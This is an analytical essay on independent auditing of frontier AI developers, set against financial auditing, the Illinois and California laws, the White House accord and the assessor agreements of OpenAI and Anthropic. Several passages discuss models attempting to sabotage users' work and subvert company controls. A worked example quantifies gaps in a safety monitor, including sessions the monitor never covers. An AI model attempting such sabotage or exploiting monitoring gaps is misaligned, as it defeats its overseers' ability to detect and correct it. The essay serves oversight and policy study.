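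It is unclear whether auditors of AI safety owe the public the same duty as financial auditors. The Supreme Court based the financial auditor's duty on securities laws that require companies to publish audited accounts. Most outside reviews of AI developers are voluntary, so the reviewer's duties come mainly from a contract with the developer. The argument for a public duty is stronger in Illinois, where the law requires an audit and publication of the report, although the act does not expressly create such a duty.

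### Reporting illegal acts

Auditors of listed companies' accounts sometimes have to alert a regulator. Congress created this duty in 1995 by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. It covers violations of any law, not only accounting rules, and works in stages:

1. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act must determine whether it probably happened and what it could cost the company.
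2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor must report formally to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard opinion.
4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send the SEC its own report within another business day, even if it resigns.

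Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what it says in such a report.

Auditors rarely reach the last stage. The SEC received only 29 of these reports between 1996 and May 2003, a period that included the Enron scandal. The low number could mean that the threat works and companies fix problems before auditors have to report to the board. It could also mean that auditors avoid conclusions that would lose them a client.

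Section 10A now applies to the firm that audits Anthropic's accounts. If the auditor learned that Anthropic had broken California's SB 53 by skipping a test, it would have to tell management and the audit committee, unless the breach was clearly inconsequential. But the auditor would probably not report the breach to the SEC, because the maximum penalty of $1 million is immaterial to a company with Anthropic's revenue. The auditor might not even learn of the breach, since Section 10A requires auditors to search only for illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts.

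Since 2017, the international ethics code for accountants has had a rule on non-compliance with laws and regulations, including public health and safety laws that are fundamental to a client's business. The accountant first raises the matter with management and the directors. If they respond inadequately, the accountant may tell an authority even when no law requires it, taking into account the harm to investors, employees or the public. An accountant who expects an imminent breach to cause substantial harm may go to the authority immediately.

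American accountants have less freedom because the US profession's version of the rule generally bars them from telling an authority without the client's consent, unless the law requires disclosure. Neither version applies to a lawful release that has a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, because the client has broken no law. The code does not bind AI evaluators who are not accountants.

### Who can sue an auditor

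American courts have limited who can sue auditors over careless reports, although auditors might be more careful if everyone who relied on their reports could sue them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on audited accounts that showed a net worth of about $1 million for a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. New York's highest court held that the lender could not sue the auditors for mere negligence, because one careless mistake could then expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. The lender could still sue for fraud, which might include certifying accounts without any genuine belief in them.

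California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had bought into Osborne, a portable computer maker, after Arthur Young approved accounts that showed a small profit instead of a loss of more than $3 million. The court held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, but others can sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor knew the report was meant to influence them in a particular transaction. The court reasoned that investors can do their own research or demand better terms, while the client controls most of the information an auditor sees.

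That reasoning fits AI audits less well. A hospital that licenses a model cannot easily run its own sabotage tests, and the people a model might hurt have no contract in which to demand better terms. Still, if the hospital relied on a published audit and lost $20 million, it would probably have no negligence claim under *Bily* unless the auditor knew the report was for that purchase.

These limits concern financial losses, and courts are more willing to allow claims for injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval and she alleged that it had not tested them properly. Someone injured by an AI model could make a similar argument, but may find it hard to show that the audit influenced anyone's decision to use the model.

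### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act. Read literally, however, the enacted text does not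 extend the audit to the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. The auditor would still check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but would not have to determine whether the developer reported an incident to the state within 72 hours.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Model safety has no auditing standards as well established as the detailed ones for financial accounts, so two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work.

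The auditor has broad access, including to unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act, but the developer may restrict note-taking for security reasons. This could conflict with the auditing standards, which normally require accountants to keep enough of a record for another experienced auditor to understand how they reached their conclusions. A workable compromise would be to keep the auditor's notes in a secure room at the developer.

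The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power
- the people who took part, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the methods and the kinds of information examined
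- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The assessment of controls could be the most useful part of the audit. An auditor who finds that a compliance officer objected to three releases and was overruled each time would have reason to question that officer's power, even if every release followed the framework. The signature makes one named person answerable for the report, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false or careless one. A developer can be fined for failing to have an audit done.

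The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably also demand an unredacted copy in a lawsuit.

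The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Suppose an auditor starts work in March 2028 and discovers in April that the developer released a model without a required sabotage test. The auditor delivers the report in October, and the developer publishes it in November. The state may learn of the breach seven months after the auditor did, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice.

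| | Section 10A | Illinois AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must look for | Illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts | Any material deviation from Section 10 of the act |
| Who hears first | Management and the audit committee | The developer, with no board committee specified |
| Must the auditor tell a regulator? | Yes, if the company should have notified the SEC and did not | No |
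| Time limit | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | 30 days for the developer after it receives the report |
| Protection from lawsuits over the warning | Yes | None in the act |
| What the public sees | The opinion on the accounts | A summary and the redacted report |

Illinois makes more public than Section 10A does, since readers should learn of material deviations even when they don't affect the company's finances. But it provides no early warning. Legislators could require auditors to tell the attorney general within a few days about a serious violation that the board has heard of and not corrected. Developers might object that staff would then be less open with auditors, but financial auditors already have such a duty, and this one would apply only after the company had a chance to fix the problem.

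### No audit duty in New York or California

New York's amended law does not require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law". California's SB 53, which New York's law closely follows, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must keep any commitments they make in that description, but they can commit to very little.

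California has instead regulated the auditors. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 cover audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, the first law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California to be registered with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also sign and date a statement of compliance and keep the records for at least ten years.

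AB 1405 partly fills a gap in whistleblower protection. It forbids registered auditors from retaliating against employees for specified whistleblowing, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It does not require a developer to rehire an audit firm whose employee spoke up.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as Mondaq reports. The exact effect is uncertain, but the law gives developers a reason to pay for an audit they don't legally need and to want a favourable one, so the quality of the credential will matter.

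### Three designs for a compliance review

A developer can commission an outside review of whether it follows its framework even where no law requires an audit. It has to decide who does the review, what the reviewer sees, how to judge compliance, what to publish, what happens after a bad result and when to repeat the review. The table gives one possible minimalist design, one more ambitious design and one comprehensive design.

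| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An accounting or consulting firm | The firm and an AI evaluator | A team that also includes security specialists |
| Information | Documents that the company selects | Any relevant document, and interviews | Also logs, test systems and the models |
| Judgement | Followed or not followed | How fully the company followed each commitment | Also why it fell short |
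| Publication | The overall result | A summary of the findings | The full report, redacted only for security |
| After a serious breach | Management receives the finding | The board must respond | No new release until the company fixes it |
| Timing | Once a year | Also after big changes to the framework | Also before important releases |

A developer can combine these designs. The Illinois audit, for example, gives auditors fairly broad access and produces a published report, but it takes place only once a year and never blocks a release.

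The comprehensive design would catch more, but it would also cost more and could delay releases, and each additional person with access to a model's weights or security plans increases the risk of a leak. A bad finding may also embarrass a company that volunteered for review while less careful rivals avoided it, which is a good argument for requiring at least a minimal review of every company. Companies can reduce the other problems with measures common in finance, such as secure reading rooms and strict confidentiality agreements.

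### Assurance levels

Readers also need to know how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Accountants already distinguish between two levels. They state that nothing they saw suggests the claim is wrong after a limited review, or that the claim is right in all material respects after a fuller examination.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use, whereas at the lower levels they can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet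 feasible.

Suppose a developer states that its monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of a model's attempts to sabotage users' work, and that in the developer's own test the monitor missed 12 of 400 attempts, or 3 percent.

At a low level of assurance, the auditor reads the test report, questions the staff who wrote it and repeats a few of the attempts. The auditor can conclude that the developer appears to have run the test as described and that the result is consistent with the claim. But with only 400 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 percent, so the true rate could be slightly above the limit. The auditor also cannot tell whether the monitor is always switched on.

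At a higher level, the auditor writes 2,000 new attempts and gets access to the monitor's code and the company's activity logs. The monitor misses 60 attempts, again 3 percent, and the interval narrows to between about 2.3 and 3.8 percent, so the monitor performs as claimed on attempts like these. However, the logs show that it was not connected to 8 percent of the sessions in which employees used the model. If sabotage is equally likely in every session, the share of attempts that go unnoticed is 0.08 + (0.92 × 0.03), or about 11 percent, much higher than the monitor's 3 percent miss rate.

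Even this auditor has to assume that the logs are genuine. An auditor at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company, which would require showing, for instance, that nobody had altered the logs or hidden a second model.

A higher level does not remove the limits of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results are informative much beyond a test's specific settings. A model might invent a kind of sabotage that appears in none of the 2,000 attempts. Conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. In the example, the conclusion should lapse as soon as the developer replaces the monitor.

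### Checking procedures and checking safeguards

Anthropic's yearly outside review covers procedure but not substance. In the monitor example, the reviewer would ask whether staff tested the monitor before release, whether the right executives received the results and whether they recorded a decision. The answers could all be yes while the monitor missed 11 percent of sabotage attempts.

Procedural reviews are still worth having because they cost less, need fewer scarce experts and can show that a company has quietly stopped doing what it promised. But readers may mistake a clean procedural review for evidence of safety.

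The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. European law required this approval before PIP could sell the implants. PIP was secretly filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. In 2017 the European Union's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test products, but had to act on any evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. French appeals courts still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

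Whether the Illinois audit examines safeguards will depend largely on how developers write their frameworks. If a framework promises that a monitor will miss fewer than 5 percent of sabotage attempts, the auditor has to check the monitor's miss rate, but if it promises only that executives will consider whether safeguards are adequate, the minutes of their meeting may be enough. This unfortunately gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since precise promises lead to a more demanding audit.

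### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord sets out four layers of oversight:

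- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

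The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it morally binding. It says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. A company that falsely told the public it was following the accord could still face a deception claim, such as the one California has brought against OpenAI over its safety statements.

On 3 December the companies agreed to dates, which the White House published. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies.

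| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors do not have to finish by a set date. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

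The wording has also changed. The September text calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the company's controls. In the December statement, which CNA (2026) quotes, the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, but if an outside firm monitors the models every day, it is operating a control rather than assessing one, and someone else should audit its work.

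The accord defines neither "auditor" nor "independent". Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on the assessors' work. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors would benefit commercially from such rules, but a legal analysis in The National Law Review also found that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require the results to be published.

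The accord has some reason to leave parts of this open. Nobody has long experience of auditing frontier models, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Requiring accredited audit firms from the start might have excluded nonprofits that know the models better. These reasons justify flexibility about technical methods more than silence on conflicts of interest, which other professions have dealt with for decades.

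### The assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

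Apollo's work comes closest to an audit. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will also publish findings, but its work is mostly technical consulting because the main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.

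The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI are in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a reasonable compromise, though if an employee contradicts the official account, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

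thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has said that longer embedded assignments will follow.

In their earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research needed access to OpenAI's records to discover the falsified logs. But the agreed limits on the investigation prevented them from determining whether OpenAI should have acted on the irregular activity in May. METR's new agreement covers alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

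Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, which could affect its independence.

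None of these arrangements would clearly satisfy the Illinois act. Apollo, for instance, is testing claims about how models behave, but the Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer complied with its framework and the rest of Section 10. From 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably need either a separate audit or a much broader agreement with one of their current assessors.

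## What makes a review independent

A reviewer is independent if no tie of pay, appointment, career or prior work could influence their judgement. Some reviewers have such ties. OpenAI chose the outside assessors it signed with in November 2026, and Anthropic pays one of its own evaluators.

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Reviewers are independent in fact if their ties do not influence their conclusion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all the ties would still trust that conclusion. An auditor who owns $50,000 of Anthropic's shares might judge the company's safeguards honestly, but few outsiders would trust the result. Another auditor might have no visible ties but privately hope for a job at Anthropic. Because nobody can observe a state of mind, rules mostly regulate appearances, so they exclude some honest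 reviewers and admit some biased ones.

A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But METR's six evaluators at Anthropic work in the company's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The table lists the main sources of dependence.

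| Source | How it can bend a review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The developer picks a reviewer it expects to be lenient | OpenAI chose its outside assessors |
| Payment | A bad finding may cost the reviewer the next contract | Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly |
| Access | The reviewer sees only what the developer shows | METR and Redwood could examine less than three weeks of OpenAI's activity |
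| Editing | Readers never see the worst evidence | Anthropic can require METR to redact findings |
| Dismissal | A reviewer who objects loses the position | A developer can end a voluntary assessment |
| Prior work | Reviewers judge their own work | SaferAI scored a framework that it had helped G42 write |
| Shares | A bad finding makes the reviewer poorer | An auditor owns Anthropic stock |
| A later job | The reviewer avoids offending a future employer | An evaluator hopes to join OpenAI |

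On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damning evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients use.

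Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Paying Accenture directly is hard to reconcile with that standard except as a temporary measure, which is how Anthropic describes it. Anthropic says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on pooled funding comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when plants no longer choose and pay their auditors.

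The old system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. However, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

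The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. By lottery, 233 plants got new rules and 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
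- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. In repeat measurements, 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

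The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

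Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the common fund and the repeat visits each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If the fee does not cover the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip them. If the fee is generous but there are no repeat visits, a plant can bribe the auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat visits are a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing in work. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Because the accuracy bonus started a year later, there is some separate evidence for it, but that evidence is not experimental. The plants under the old rules show that certification and a three-year limit were not enough by themselves.

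Parts of this design would work for AI. A second team could repeat a random 20 percent of an auditor's tests of a monitor. If the auditor faked one result, the team would have a 20 percent chance of repeating that test. If the auditor faked five, the chance of repeating at least one of those tests would be about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). But no second team can measure whether a remaining risk is "acceptable", because there is no correct measurement to compare with the auditor's answer.

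Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. Honest reports might not have made the air cleaner if the regulator had never used them.

### Bias in honest reviewers

Many of Gujarat's auditors made up numbers. Experiments by Don Moore, Max Bazerman and their colleagues suggest that honest reviewers also tend to favour whoever hired them.

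*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which participants read the same information about a fictional company and valued it as its buyer, its seller or an auditor for one side. The researchers then asked the auditors for a private estimate of the true value and rewarded accuracy, so the auditors no longer gained by pleasing the client. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30 percent higher than the buyers' auditors did, apparently because each group had come to believe its client's side.

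The same article describes a test of 139 professional auditors, who judged whether ambiguous accounts followed accounting rules. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. Neither experiment put participants at risk of losing a real client or a licence. Auditors doing real audits might be more careful because investors can sue them, or less careful because the client is paying them.

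Bazerman and his co-authors concluded that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of that claim, since the same firms became far more accurate when their incentives changed. But unconscious bias needs room for interpretation, and a pollution reading leaves little. Counting how many sabotage attempts a monitor misses is similar to the Gujarat auditors' work, but deciding whether a 3 percent miss rate is adequate is closer to what the accountants did with the ambiguous accounts. Better incentives may help less with that kind of judgment.

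Disclosing a tie may not help either. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if they didn't have to disclose this and about $24 if they did. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the bias. One experiment with coin jars proves little about professional auditors, but it is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone. The list of conflicts in an Illinois audit report will help a sceptical reader, but it may not make the auditor more careful.

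### Arthur Andersen at Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had several of these ties to the energy company Enron at once. Its auditors had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit and charged $5.7 million for advice on partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked for Andersen.

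One of Andersen's experts, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off the work. That November, Enron admitted it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The US Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

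People often blame consulting fees for weakening auditors' independence, but the evidence is mixed. A 2002 study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson linked high consulting fees to signs of manipulated earnings. A study by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam that same year found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

The $52 million was also less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But David Duncan, the partner in charge, had built his career on Enron and had far more to lose than the firm. A measure of dependence should therefore focus on the person who signs and that person's team. Accenture as a whole could easily survive losing Anthropic, but Faculty, the specialist unit that leads the evaluation, may depend on the work much more.

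### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that designs meet safety rules. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed most of its employees who do this work. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them, promotes them and can dismiss them.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifiers who answered, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee's 2020 report also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing certifiers knew about the test, but no one told the FAA.

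The figures are alarming because these certifiers had legal authority that no compliance officer at an AI developer has. However, perceived pressure does not prove that anyone approved an unsafe part, and people may answer an employer's survey cautiously. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new certifier and created penalties for managers who interfere with their work. In a 2021 FAA survey of 32 people, about a third still had concerns about pressure or independence, which suggests that the problem had not gone away.

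### Remedies

Most proposals deal with one or two sources of dependence and leave the others alone.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Required in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors hire and dismiss the reviewer | Managers' control over appointment and dismissal | The company still pays | No |
| No fee that depends on the result | The most direct reward for a good report | The hope of next year's contract | Yes |
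| No financial interest between the two parties | Shares | Fees, jobs and friendships | Yes |
| No advisory work | Prior work, other fees | The audit fee | Not expressly |
| Rotation | The value of keeping one client | The wish to please the next client | No |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job soon | Hope of a job later | No |
| Regulator assigns, common fund pays | Appointment, payment, dismissal | Access, editing, later jobs | No |
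| Licensing | Incompetence | The client's choice among licensed firms | No, only demonstrated competence |
| A supervisor of auditors | Careless or dishonest work | Pressure on the supervisor | No |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Limited access | Closeness to the people under review | No |

The Illinois General Assembly bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring auditors "free from financial conflicts". The developer may still choose, pay and replace its auditor.

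The act also does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, and the audit fee cannot count, because the act allows it. A partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic may or may not count. A strict reading of the ban might even exclude an accounting firm whose pension fund holds a little Alphabet stock. The SEC avoids this problem for financial auditors by objecting to indirect holdings only when they are material.

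A ban on result-dependent fees leaves most of an auditor's financial incentive to please the developer, because a harsh report can still lose it future work. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects six more years of work. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points then costs the auditor 0.3 × $30 million, or $9 million, in expected fees. If a rotation rule leaves only two more years, the expected cost falls to $3 million, and in the auditor's last year it is zero. Random assignment makes it zero every year, as long as the developer has no other work to offer.

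Rotating auditors is unpopular with companies because each new auditor has to learn the business. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must change after five years, but the audit firm may stay. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of compulsory rotation of firms after Enron, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it. At AI developers, rotation would often mean losing the only outsiders who know the systems.

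Having reviewers report to independent directors helps when managers are the problem. Since 2002, the audit committee of a listed US company has had to hire, pay and oversee the company's auditor. OpenAI's safety committee could do the same for the company's safety assessors. But Enron had an audit committee, led by a former accounting professor. Senate investigators found that Enron's lead auditor, David Duncan, told the committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting pushed limits and carried high risk. The directors did little in response.

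The hope of a later job can affect even the people who supervise auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used the board's confidential information to learn which audits it would inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating by staff on training exams. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI developers and auditors in either direction.

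Inspections seem to make auditors more careful. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in controls. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Without such a body, licensing AI auditors may achieve as little as licensing did in Gujarat.

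Reviewers depend least on the company they review when a regulator assigns them and they are paid from a common fund. This remedy is also the closest to the one that worked in Gujarat, but it is rare because the companies under review usually oppose it. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study.

The fee also has to be high enough to pay for the work. In England, a central body appoints the auditors of most local authorities and sets the scale of fees. An official review in 2020 concluded that the fees were at least 25 percent too low. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished about 1 percent of that year's audits. These auditors did not depend on their clients for their appointment, but their reports arrived too late to be much use.

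### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible federal law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or third parties they license would test models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and the government could block a model's release, training or internal use after a defined procedure (Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026)).

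Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a proposal to have independent evaluators work inside each developer with "employee-like access". Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait.

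In his first essay, in September, Amodei wrote that the embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

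The proposal is strongest on access. METR and Redwood could not go back to OpenAI's irregular activity in May, but a permanent evaluator could do so without negotiating again. A legal right of access would also stop a developer from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

Voluntary reviews do not go that far. OpenAI is giving Apollo access to "selected" models and training data in the first stage of Apollo's work, according to terms quoted by thezvi. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes such limits to intellectual property, which even well-meaning laboratories have to hide.

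Access is also less useful to reviewers if employees will not talk to them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this description (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

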